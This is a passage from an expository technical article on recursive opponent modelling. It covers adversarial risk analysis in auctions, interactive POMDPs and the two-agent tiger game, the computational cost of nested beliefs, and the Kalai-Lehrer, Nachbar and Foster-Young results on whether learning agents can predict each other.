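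In the published example, Apollo also considers every value between 100 and 200 equally likely for Daphne. The formula (d/200)⁹ instead assumes he is certain that her value is 200. He would have to average over the possible values, as *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Ejaz, Joshi and Joe, 2020) does in a similar example. He then expects lower bids from Daphne, and when the book is worth 170 to him, he bids about 129 instead of 153. Daphne's best bid falls to about 138, and her expected profit rises to 34.5.

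If Daphne bids 138 but Apollo follows the 90% rule, she expects to make only 3.7. If she bids 156.2 against the Apollo who averages, she always wins, but makes 18.8 instead of 34.5. The two versions of Apollo have the same distribution of values and reason equally well. They differ only in what they think a hypothetical level-0 Daphne would do.

### Tracking an opponent's beliefs during play

Daphne and Apollo bid only once. In longer interactions, the opponent also learns, so an agent predicting it has to track the opponent's beliefs without seeing them. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) extends a standard planning model to do this.

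The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent can't see the state of the world directly. A POMDP consists of the possible states, the agent's actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation in each state, and the rewards. The agent updates its belief about the state and looks ahead as in the two-type game.

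An interactive POMDP replaces the state with an interactive state, which pairs a physical state with a model of the other agent. The model gives probabilities for the other agent's next action. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the model subintentional if it is a simple rule, such as fixed action frequencies. An intentional model instead contains the other agent's beliefs and rewards, with the assumption that the agent maximises expected reward. Those beliefs can also be about interactive states, so they can include a model of the first agent, which can in turn include a model of the other agent, and so on.

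Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can read or rewrite the other's model directly. An agent can change what the other believes only by changing what it observes. After each round, the agent updates its belief in two stages:

1. In the prediction stage, the agent takes each interactive state in turn and solves the other agent's model to find what it would have done. It works out how the two actions together would have changed the physical state, what the other agent might have observed, and what it would believe after each of those observations.
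2. In the correction stage, the agent uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the resulting interactive states on its own observation.

In the example, two agents face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. An agent gets 10 for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again, so what the other agent has heard is no longer useful. The other agent usually hears a creak when this happens.

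Suppose the first agent doesn't know where the tiger is, and knows that the second agent considers both sides equally likely. Solving the second agent's model shows that the second agent will listen. It will then put the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.85 or 0.15, depending on the growl it hears. The first agent also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

| Tiger's position | Second agent's probability for left | After prediction | After correction |
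|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The first agent now assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and 0.745 to the second agent having heard a growl from the left, although it never observed what the second agent heard.

Tracking these beliefs can improve predictions considerably. In a three-round version of the tiger game, the first agent starts with no information about the second agent's beliefs. After one round of listening, it can assign probability 0.966 to the second agent listening again. An ordinary POMDP that treats the other agent as fixed noise would keep this probability at 0.8, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that it plans less well as a result. The tiger game isn't adversarial, since neither agent gains from the other's losses, but the same update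 applies in games where they do.

### Where the chain of models stops

The chain of models has to end in a belief that the agent doesn't derive from a further model. In a finitely nested interactive POMDP, it ends at level 0 with a subintentional model or an ordinary POMDP, and each level above that adds computation. A fixed level 0 makes sense if there is evidence about how people play without much thought, such as records of past bids. But Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi warn that an agent with a fixed depth may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

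Banks and colleagues prefer to base the depth on what the analyst knows. The analyst adds layers as long as they have information about the next one. At the first layer where they have none, they use a non-informative distribution, which is meant to reflect no opinion.

In the penalty kick, this choice can still determine the answer. Suppose the kicker has no idea what the goalkeeper expects of her, and treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then q is as likely to be above one half as below it, so she predicts a dive to the left with probability one half, and she should kick right.

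Now suppose she adds one more layer to her model before claiming ignorance. She assumes that the goalkeeper expects her to kick to the better side given her guess about his dive, but doesn't know what that guess is. Kicking right is better whenever she thinks a left dive is more than 25% likely. If he treats every guess from 0 to 100% as equally likely, he expects her to kick right three quarters of the time. He will then dive right, so she should kick left. With or without the extra layer, she claims ignorance and expects to score 80% of the time, but the side she should kick to is reversed.

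An equilibrium condition removes the need for a last layer. Wang (2011), in *Two Applications of Adversarial Risk Analysis*, uses a version called mirroring to choose a route for a convoy when insurgents are deciding where to plant bombs. The commander reproduces the insurgents' analysis, taking into account that they are analysing her in the same way. She looks for two mutually consistent predictions, in which each side's predicted behaviour is the best response to what it expects of its opponent.

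When the payoffs are common knowledge, this condition removes most of the advantage of having a model. In the penalty kick, the only mutually supporting predictions are the two minimax strategies, so the kicker expects to score equally often with either kick, and the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. Mirroring is more useful when the sides are unsure about each other's payoffs, as in Wang's convoy problem, because the commander can use her own beliefs about what the insurgents value.

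### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

An equilibrium condition also limits what the agent may believe about its opponent. In 1982, Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey disagreed with the game theorist John Harsanyi over whether a rational agent has to accept such limits.

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) worked out what follows if players assign personal probabilities to each other's moves, as they would to any other uncertain event. According to a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), they held that in a game played once, the only opinion a player needs is about how the opponent will behave. The opponent's payoffs and rationality matter only as evidence about that behaviour.

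Isaac Levi explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that, on Kadane and Larkey's view, no principle of Bayesian rationality determines which probabilities a player should give to the opponent's moves. On this view, what the opponent's goals are, whether the opponent is rational, and whether the opponent thinks the player is rational are all empirical questions.

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that rejecting game theory's solutions meant "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality.

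Kadane and Larkey could accept much of this. An agent with strong evidence that its opponent is rational should use it, like any other evidence. The remaining dispute is about how far such evidence narrows the prediction, which varies from game to game. In the auction, Daphne can infer that Apollo won't bid more than the book is worth to him. In matching pennies, the evidence rules out nothing, because the chain of predictions can go on forever with every player choosing rationally at every step.

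Harsanyi needs more than mutual rationality to reach his Bayesian equilibrium. As *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* explains, the players' beliefs must also fit a common prior, as if chance had drawn each player from a population whose make-up everyone knows. Banks and colleagues regard this as unrealistic in security problems, where adversaries conceal information. Kadane and Larkey have a stronger case than Harsanyi in these problems, because the agent has no good reason to think that the adversary shares its prior.

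An agent that is free to choose its beliefs still needs a way to choose them. Wang quotes an objection that the economist Roger Myerson made in 1991. A player who imagines being in the opponent's position finds that the opponent must first predict the player, which is "the problem that he started with". Myerson concluded that the player should solve everyone's problem at once, as equilibrium theory does. Adversarial risk analysis is a workable alternative, but only once the player has judged where to stop this chain of predictions.

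It is also unclear whether probabilities for an adversary's moves make sense. Decision theorists usually define a person's probability for an event through bets. If someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar if it rains and having a known 30% chance of receiving a dollar, their probability for rain is 0.3. An adversary, unlike the weather, might react to such bets.

*Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005) gives an example in which two players each get 7 if both choose the second of two actions, 1 if both choose the first, and 0 if they differ. Both would naturally choose the second. If each player also has a side bet that pays 8 when the other chooses the first action, they get 9 each if both choose the first, but still 7 each if both choose the second. The second action is no longer the obvious choice, so the bets may have changed the behaviour they were supposed to measure.

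Aumann and Dreze found a way to define the probabilities without adding bets to the game. Their agent ranks lotteries whose prizes are outcomes of the game or the chance to play it with one of the agent's own strategies. If the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the agent always prefers a lottery that does better whatever the adversary does, it ranks the lotteries as if it had probabilities for the adversary's moves and maximised expected utility. This supports Kadane and Larkey's claim that the same decision rule applies to opponents and to the weather, but it doesn't tell an agent which probabilities to have.

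### Learning whether the opponent is strategic

If the agent and its opponent meet repeatedly, the agent can replace some of these judgements with data. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) does this for an agent that learns the value of its actions by trial and error. At level 1, the agent predicts the opponent's next move from how often the opponent has made each move before, counting some imaginary earlier moves that represent the agent's prior. At level 2, it also estimates how much each action is worth to the opponent, and assumes that the opponent predicts the agent's moves from their frequencies.

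In one experiment, two players repeatedly played chicken, a game in which each wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. A learning adversary exploited the level-1 agent, but the level-2 agent outperformed the same adversary. But the level-2 agent had a large advantage over most real defenders because it could see the rewards its opponent received. Gallego and colleagues also chose the agent's level in advance, so it didn't have to find out what kind of opponent it faced.

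In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) have the agent learn the opponent's level. The agent is a traveller on a 6-by-6 grid of road junctions. Each road she takes has a cost, and she gets a payoff the first time she reaches a junction, but she knows the costs and payoffs only roughly in advance. On each turn, an opponent who knows them exactly can cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30%.

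A non-strategic (level-0) opponent cuts the payoff at the best junction. A strategic (level-1) opponent expects the traveller to avoid that junction and usually cuts the payoff at the second-best one. The traveller at first considers the two types equally likely. When a payoff is lower than she expected, either the opponent has cut it or her estimate was too high. She compares how likely the payoff would be under each explanation and shifts her belief towards the type that fits better.

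In simulations on 100 sets of costs and payoffs, the traveller's average reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Taking the opponent into account raised her reward by nearly 5 points when there was one and lowered it by nearly 5 when there wasn't. She did better against the strategic opponent than against the non-strategic one, because his extra layer of reasoning led him to cut at the second-best junction, where cuts do less harm.

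The traveller's updating rule is slow when the opponent never changes type, as in these simulations. Suppose each observation is 7/3 times as likely under the non-strategic type as under the strategic one. After one observation, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a non-strategic opponent from 0.5 to 0.7. The traveller's rule starts with one imaginary sighting of each type, then adds 0.7 to the non-strategic count and 0.3 to the strategic count. The probability therefore rises only to 1.7/3, or about 0.57. After ten such observations, the rule gives 0.77, while Bayes' theorem for a fixed type gives more than 0.999.

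The comparison was also between a traveller who modelled the opponent and one who assumed there was no opponent, so it can't show how much of the gain came from learning the opponent's type and how much from knowing he was there. Whenever there was an opponent, he was one of the two types on the traveller's list.

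## What recursive modelling costs in computation

The traveller on the grid had only two types of opponent to consider, and she could predict both with a simple rule. Recursive modelling takes far more computation when the agent has to solve each possible opponent's decision problem, and each of those problems contains several possible models of the agent. Steinhardt gave the amount of computation as a reason to avoid the method.

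Suppose the agent considers 10 possible models of its opponent, each of these contains 10 possible models of the agent, and so on for four layers. The agent then has 10 problems to solve in the first layer, 100 in the second, 1,000 in the third and 10,000 in the fourth, or 11,110 in total. A fifth layer would add 100,000 more. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give the general rule for interactive POMDPs, in which the agent tracks what its opponent believes. If each level has at most M models, planning at nesting depth l means solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs.

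The total of 11,110 is an upper limit, because the same model may appear in several places. If all the models in a layer contain the same 10 candidates for the next layer, the agent can solve each candidate once and reuse the answer, so four layers take 40 solutions. This works for level-k players, who all model each lower level in the same way. It works less well for opponents with private information, because opponents who have seen different things will usually have different expectations of the agent.

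In a long game, the number of rounds can affect the amount of computation more than the number of candidate models at the start. In each round of the two-agent tiger game, the other agent can hear a growl from the left or right, and a creak from the left, a creak from the right or no creak. Each of these six combinations can leave it with a different belief, so one model can turn into 6 after one round, 216 after three and about 60 million after ten.

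### The cost of planning without recursion

Some of this computation would be needed even without an opponent. A single agent in the tiger problem has three actions and can hear a growl from the left or the right, so the number of possible futures also grows up to sixfold each round.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi report that interactive POMDPs with a fixed nesting depth are PSPACE-hard when the number of rounds is finite and undecidable when it is infinite, "just like for POMDPs". Both terms describe difficulty in the worst case. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class, and nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem. An undecidable problem is one that no program can answer correctly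 in every case.

Both results therefore apply even when the tiger problem has no other agent to model. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) cites PSPACE-hardness in arguing that interactive POMDPs are often intractable, and recommends a simpler type of model wherever the situation allows one. That advice is sensible, but the hardness result doesn't show that recursion causes the intractability.

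Undecidability also doesn't prevent an agent that discounts later rewards from approximating the best plan. The agent can apply the look-ahead equation repeatedly, and each repetition shrinks the error by a constant factor. If payoffs lie between −100 and 100 and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, 88 repetitions bring the error below 0.1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that this works at any fixed nesting depth, although later repetitions can take much longer than early ones.

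In the LessWrong post *Decision theory and zero-sum game theory, NP and PSPACE*, jessicata (2018) proposed that having an adversary in itself makes planning harder. In a one-player problem, the question is whether some set of choices reaches a goal, such as filling a bag with items worth at least a certain amount without exceeding a weight limit. Finding a good selection may be difficult, but checking one only takes some addition. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check in this way. In the board game Reversi, the question is whether the player has a move such that, whatever the opponent replies, the player has a next move, and so on until the player wins. A winning strategy must cover every sequence of replies, so there is no obvious quick way to check it. Deciding who wins on a board of any size is a PSPACE problem, and most researchers believe that the hardest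 PSPACE problems are harder than anything in NP.

Two comments on the post qualify this comparison. Paul Christiano pointed out that if nature behaves randomly, a game against nature is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Another commenter noted that a zero-sum game returns to NP if the agent can perfectly simulate its opponent, because the agent then has only one outcome to check for each plan. So planning gets harder when the agent must prepare for many possible responses, whether they come from an adversary or from chance.

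A good opponent model can therefore make planning easier. *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2024) compares how hard it is to find the agent's best strategy with and without opponent models. It covers two-player zero-sum games in which the opponent knows something the agent doesn't, such as who holds which cards. In the table, "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP, and "polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game tree.

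| What the agent has | Without randomising | With randomising |
|---|---|---|
| One opponent model, or several with probabilities | Proportional to the size of the tree | Proportional to the size of the tree |
| Several opponent models without probabilities | NP-hard, even with two models | Polynomial |
| No opponent model | NP-hard | Polynomial |

These results assume that the agent is given the models. Using a model takes little computation, so the extra computation in recursive modelling goes into producing one. An agent that has no model but can randomise can also compute its minimax strategy in reasonable time, at least when the game tree is small enough to write down.

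These costs combine in adversarial risk analysis, which simulates many possible opponents and counts their choices. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, considers a defender who divides resources among several targets in steps of 10%. An attacker sees the division, then chooses his own. With n targets, the defender simulates 10^n possible attackers and estimates the outcome of each pair of choices from 10^n points. Even with only one layer of modelling, this takes about 1.2 million computations for two targets, 4.4 billion for three and 10 quadrillion for five.

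Most of the growth in computation from two targets to five comes from the number of possible choices and outcomes. Even if the defender already knew the attacker's probabilities in the five-target problem, she would need about 100 billion computations to evaluate every pair of choices. A minimax defender using the same exhaustive method would too. Simulating the attackers multiplies the number of computations by about 100,000.

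### What nesting adds

Nested beliefs can be hard to work out even when there is nothing to plan. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) studies a problem in which an observer knows the initial situation, watches a series of events, and must then say whether a statement such as "Ann believes that Bob believes the box is empty" is true. The problem is PSPACE-complete, even though it involves no payoffs, choices or probabilities.

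The proof translates the kind of question found in Reversi into a question about nested beliefs, so a fast way to work out nested beliefs could also be used to answer the hardest questions in PSPACE. Ann believes a statement if it holds in every situation she considers possible, and considers it possible if it holds in at least one of them. Nesting these conditions produces the same alternation of "for every" and "there is" as in Reversi. Van de Pol and colleagues also examined whether the problem becomes manageable when certain features, such as the number of agents, stay small. It stays hard for most combinations of features, and they proved it manageable for only one. These are worst-case results, so many everyday cases may still be easy.

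Nesting also makes beliefs hard to write down. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. A level-1 belief also covers the other agent's number, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so it is a curve for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief must spread probability over all the curves the other agent might hold. A curve can have any shape, so there is no limit to how many numbers it might take to describe one.

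*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) concludes that beliefs nested two or more deep have no general computable representation. Any program that represents such a belief will fail to assign a probability to some of the possible lower-level beliefs. A designer can make the representation computable by allowing only curves with a limited number of parameters, or by starting from a finite list of candidates, as in the example with 10 models per layer, but the agent will then be unable to represent some of the beliefs its opponent might hold.

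The designer also has to decide what goes into the models. In the four-layer example, the agent needs probabilities for its 10 models of the opponent, and each model above the bottom layer needs probabilities for the 10 models inside it. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 sets of probabilities. Each set requires nine numbers, since the tenth follows from the others, so the designer needs 9,999 numbers. Sharing the candidates within each layer reduces the total to 31 sets and 279 numbers.

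*Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP* (Woodward and Wood, 2012) proposes interactive POMDPs for robots that learn from human teachers. It leaves open how deep the nesting should be, which model should sit at the bottom, and how to divide limited computing power between nesting, looking further ahead and representing beliefs more accurately. A faster computer would ease the last problem, but the designer would still need to know what a particular opponent believes.

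### Best responses to automata and programs

Responding to an opponent can be difficult even if the opponent has no model of the agent. Game theorists have studied this with finite automata that play repeated games. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states and plays a set action in each. The other player's action then determines its next state. The grim opponent from the prisoner's dilemma needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing.

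Finding the best response to one known automaton is easy, because the agent always knows which state the automaton is in. Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that the problem stays manageable with any fixed number of known opponents, but becomes NP-hard if the number of opponents can grow. Elchanan Ben-Porath found in 1990 that the problem is also hard with a single opponent if the agent has only probabilities for which automaton it faces and the list of possible automata can grow. The agent must track the state that each candidate would be in, and ten candidates with ten states each can be in up to 10 billion combinations.

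An opponent that can run any program may play a strategy that has no computable best response. Vicki Knoblauch proved in 1994 that such strategies exist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The automata results don't rule out that a faster computer would help, but it wouldn't help against these strategies.

### Cheaper approximations

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduce the computation by sampling. The agent replaces the full probability distribution with a few hundred or a few thousand particles, each pairing a possible state of the world with a possible model of the opponent. After each round, it updates every particle, weights the results by how well they fit its own observation, and draws a new set of particles according to these weights.

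At deeper levels, each particle contains its own set of particles, so 1,000 particles per level means a million at level 2. In the tiger game, updating the agent's belief with 1,000 particles per level took 0.33 seconds at level 1 and 11 minutes 41 seconds at level 2. Sampling was still faster than a method that used a regular grid of points, which took 77 minutes at level 2.

The agent gives up accuracy in return. With one level of nesting and two rounds to play, the largest loss that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz observed in the tiger game was 5.61 with 100 particles, and they observed no loss with 1,000. The limits they proved were much looser, at 64.73 with 100 particles and 41.53 with 1,000. They found no useful limit for deeper nesting, because a tiny error in estimating the opponent's belief can completely change its predicted action.

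Merging models that predict the same behaviour also saves computation. In the tiger game with one round left, an agent listens if it assigns a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 to the tiger being on the left, and otherwise opens the door that seems safer. An opponent that assigns 0.5 and one that assigns 0.8 will therefore both listen, so the agent modelling the opponent can treat them as one. The infinitely many possible beliefs reduce to three groups, one for each action.

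*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) applies this idea to longer games. Merging loses nothing if the models predict the same behaviour for the rest of the game, but the agent has to solve all the initial models to find out which ones do. Zeng and Doshi save time by solving a model only if its beliefs differ enough from those of every model already solved. This introduces some error, but it was about ten times faster than their earlier clustering method for a similar loss in quality. They also tried merging models that predict the same current action, even if their later predictions differ. This leaves at most one group per action, but the agent can lose track of differences that matter later.

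Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, reduce computation more by making a stronger assumption. In their method, I-POMDP Lite, the agent may be unsure of the state of the world, but it assumes that its opponent can see the state and expects the agent to see it too. The agent then needs only one prediction for each state and doesn't have to track the opponent's beliefs. With k levels of reasoning, h rounds and |S| states, computing these predictions takes O(kh|S|²) time, so doubling the number of levels only about doubles the time. The agent's own planning takes additional time, which depends on how many of its own possible beliefs it samples.

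Hoang and Low compared I-POMDP Lite with an approximate interactive POMDP in a zero-sum game with 10 states. The approximate interactive POMDP took 177 seconds to plan two rounds ahead and ran out of memory when planning three. I-POMDP Lite planned ten rounds ahead in 24 seconds.

| Average score against | Interactive POMDP, two rounds ahead | I-POMDP Lite, one round ahead | I-POMDP Lite, ten rounds ahead |
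|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent with limited observations | 13.3 | 15.2 | 17.4 |
| Opponent that sees the state | −37.9 | 15.2 | 24.7 |

The interactive POMDP modelled the first opponent correctly but not the second. I-POMDP Lite did better against both in this game, even though its model is less realistic and takes less computation. But both opponents reasoned at level 0, so the test doesn't show how well I-POMDP Lite predicts opponents that reason more deeply. An agent using it also can't plan to mislead its opponent about the state, because it assumes the opponent always sees the state.

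Recent proposals simplify other parts of the calculation. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) uses an approximation in which the agent plans as if it will know the opponent's level after the next move. The number of problems to solve then grows only in proportion to the level, but the agent assigns no value to probing its opponent. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) sets a maximum depth and considers fewer models at deeper levels. For example, an agent that considers 10, 5, 2 and 1 models at successive layers has 10 + 50 + 100 + 100 = 260 problems to solve, instead of the 11,110 it would have with 10 models at every layer. This reduction is worthwhile only if the omitted deeper models rarely affect the agent's choice.

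Other researchers avoid explicit nesting altogether. A method described in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) represents all the agents' beliefs as a single point in a geometric space and tracks how that point moves. This avoids the exponential growth, but it covers only the agents' beliefs about the world, not their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

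A language model can also predict what someone will do without solving a stack of decision problems. But *Mind the Perspective* (2026) identifies nested questions, such as where Alice thinks Bob will search for something, as a particular challenge for these models. The paper's program restores some of the nesting by working out what Alice knows about the situation, then what Bob would know from Alice's point of view, and using the result to answer the question. It follows only the chain of beliefs needed for that question, so it avoids most of the branching that makes recursive planning computationally demanding. Answering a question about a story is easier than predicting an adversary in one respect, though, because the characters aren't trying to mislead the program.

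### How many levels are worth modelling

Extra levels of modelling are useful only if opponents reason that deeply. In experiments that Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, players chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two thirds of the average won a prize. A player who expects the others to average 50 picks 33, and one who expects them to pick 33 picks 22. Many first choices fell near these two numbers, which correspond to one and two levels of reasoning. Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of about 1.5 levels fits behaviour in many games.

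Simulations also show diminishing gains from deeper reasoning. In *How Much Does it Help to Know What she Knows you Know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested agents in four competitive games. Agents that modelled their opponent's beliefs clearly outperformed those that didn't, and agents that also modelled what the opponent believed about them did better still. A third level added much less. Since each level multiplies the number of problems to solve when models aren't shared, these results are good evidence for stopping at two levels against similar opponents, but weaker evidence for stopping there against computer opponents built to reason further.

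Reasoning at the wrong depth can be worse than playing safe. Li and colleagues describe a contract bridge deal in which one player has a safe option that wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. A riskier option wins 70% of the time against an opponent who reasons at level 1, but only 40% against one at level 3. In the real deal, the player reasoned at level 2 and chose the riskier option, but the opponent was at level 3 and won. If the opponent must be at one of these two levels, the riskier option is better only when the player is more than two thirds sure that the opponent is at level 1.

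## Can two agents each hold a correct model of the other?

Two level-k players, like the pair in the bridge deal, can't both be right about each other, because each assumes the other reasons at a lower level than itself. More computing power doesn't change this. For both to be right, they need a different kind of model, and game theorists and computer scientists took more than twenty years to find one that covers a broad range of opponents.

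### Programs that predict each other

The most direct way to predict a program is to run it. But if both players in matching pennies are programs that begin by running each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever shows a coin. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley would expect Vizzini to think. Programs that stop simulating after a fixed number of layers do finish, but each relies on a guess about the bottom layer, as level-k players do.

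Prediction can also fail when only one side simulates the other. Suppose the agent wants to match the adversary's move and uses a rule to estimate, from the moves so far, the probability that the adversary will show heads next. An adversary that can run this rule shows tails whenever the probability is above one half, and heads otherwise. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that the rule is wrong by at least one half in every round, whether or not it comes from Bayes' theorem. For example, if the rule gives heads a probability of 0.7, the agent shows heads, the adversary shows tails and the agent loses. The agent avoids losing only when the rule gives exactly one half and the agent tosses a coin.

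This is a diagonal argument, like the one Alan Turing used to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. The adversary needs only the agent's rule and one extra comparison. If the rule is a program, the adversary's strategy is a program too, so no program can learn to predict every program. An agent can therefore predict only a limited class of opponents, and its actual opponent may not be in that class.

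### Learning from a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) showed that two players learn to predict the future course of play if each considers the other's actual strategy possible. The players repeat a game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a prior over the other's strategies, updates it by Bayes' theorem and plays a best response, giving later payoffs less weight than earlier ones. Both priors must have a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually uses. Under these conditions, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

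The reason is easiest to see with an opponent that doesn't randomise. Suppose the agent's prior gives the opponent's actual strategy a probability of one in a million. That strategy predicts every move correctly and with certainty, so its probability never falls. It at least doubles whenever the agent had given the actual move a probability of one half or less. Nineteen doublings bring it to just over one half, and a twentieth would take it above 1. The agent can therefore give the actual move a probability of one half or less in at most 19 rounds, however long the game lasts.

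Even then, the agent learns only about situations that arise, so it may never discover how a grim-trigger opponent would react to a defection. In a zero-sum game, two players who predict each other correctly end up with about what their minimax strategies would have guaranteed from the start.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes the grain of truth and doesn't explain how the players come to have it. The grain of truth problem is to find a broad class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class includes the grim strategy, for which the set round never comes.

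Whatever probabilities an agent assigns to these strategies, its best response is one of them. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the agent should too. Until then, both players have always cooperated, so the agent only has to decide when to start defecting. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that knows its opponent will first defect in round 10 should defect in round 9. It then gets 5 + 1 = 6 in those two rounds, compared with 3 + 1 = 4 if it waits until round 10.

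Adding one strategy to the class can break this property. Suppose we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. An agent that has defected may now want to cooperate again, even though its opponent has just defected, because a tit-for-tat player would cooperate in return. No strategy in the enlarged class resumes cooperating right after the opponent defects, so the best response can be outside the class.

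Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that adding the missing strategy may not fix the problem. If the first agent's best response is missing from the second agent's class, adding it changes the second agent's beliefs and so may change its best response. That new best response may be missing from the first agent's class, and adding it there can change the first agent's best response in turn. The designer therefore needs a class that already contains the best responses of agents who form their beliefs from it.

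### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

Nachbar showed that many natural classes can't have this property. In the version of the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), each player has a class of strategies, and the opponent's beliefs cover that class. The theorem concerns three conditions:

- **Learnability:** If both players use strategies from their classes, each player's predictions of the next move become accurate in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
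- **Diversity:** The classes include simple variants of their own strategies. For each strategy of one player that doesn't randomise, the other player's class has one that responds to its choices by any fixed rule, such as always showing the opposite side. For each strategy that randomises, the same class has one that doesn't, and that picks only actions to which the original gives at least some minimum probability.
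- **Consistency:** Each player's class contains a best response to that player's beliefs, or strategies that come arbitrarily close to one.

However patient the players are, no beliefs meet all three conditions in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, or any other game in which each player can guarantee more by randomising than by sticking to one action. If the players care little enough about the future, the theorem also covers every game in which neither player has an action that is always at least as good as the alternatives.

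The proof uses the diagonal argument again. For any strategy in the agent's class that doesn't randomise, diversity means the agent considers it possible that the adversary runs the same strategy and shows the opposite side. Nachbar calls this opposing strategy the "evil twin". Learnability means an agent facing the twin would learn to predict it, and would then expect to lose every round. The agent could do better by tossing a coin, so its original strategy can't be a best response to its beliefs.

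No randomising strategy in the class is a best response to the evil twin either. If one were, every action it might choose would be optimal, so its non-randomising variants would be best responses too. By diversity, at least one of those variants is in the class, but no non-randomising strategy in the class is a best response to the evil twin.

The conditions conflict, for example, when both players predict from move counts. Suppose each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. These beliefs are diverse, and each player would learn the other's probability if it were fixed. But each player shows the side that would do best against the other's past moves, so neither shows heads with a fixed probability. As Nachbar puts it, each player seems "certain that he were more sophisticated than his opponent".

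Limiting the complexity of the opponents an agent considers leads to the same result. An agent might consider every opponent that remembers only the last ten moves, or every opponent that a finite automaton can represent. To exploit what it learns about them, it needs a strategy that exceeds the limit. According to the published version of Nachbar's first paper (1997), each player will then choose a strategy that its opponent had ruled out.

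The theorem allows two players to hold correct models of each other if one of its conditions fails. If each player is certain of the other's strategy and the two strategies form an equilibrium, the beliefs are learnable and consistent but not diverse. This leaves unexplained how the players arrived at matching beliefs before the game. The prisoner's dilemma is an exception for a different reason, since defecting is always the better action in a single round.

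Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, weakens the first condition by requiring only that players can learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. This is possible in many of the games that Nachbar covers, including coordination games, where players do well by making matching choices. Rational learning can therefore succeed in some games, but coordination games offer little guidance about an adversary, who gains when the agent's prediction is wrong.

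### Foster and Young's impossibility theorem

Nachbar's theorem depends on what the players believe possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no such condition on beliefs. They assume instead that the players are unsure of each other's payoffs. Their theorem has four premises:

1. Two players repeat a game that is very close to a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability, as in matching pennies.
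2. Before play starts, chance changes each payoff by a small amount drawn from a continuous range. The amounts are independent and never change again, and each player sees only its own payoffs.
3. Both players always maximise their expected payoff given their predictions. They can be patient or impatient.
4. Each player predicts from the observed moves, using any method at all.

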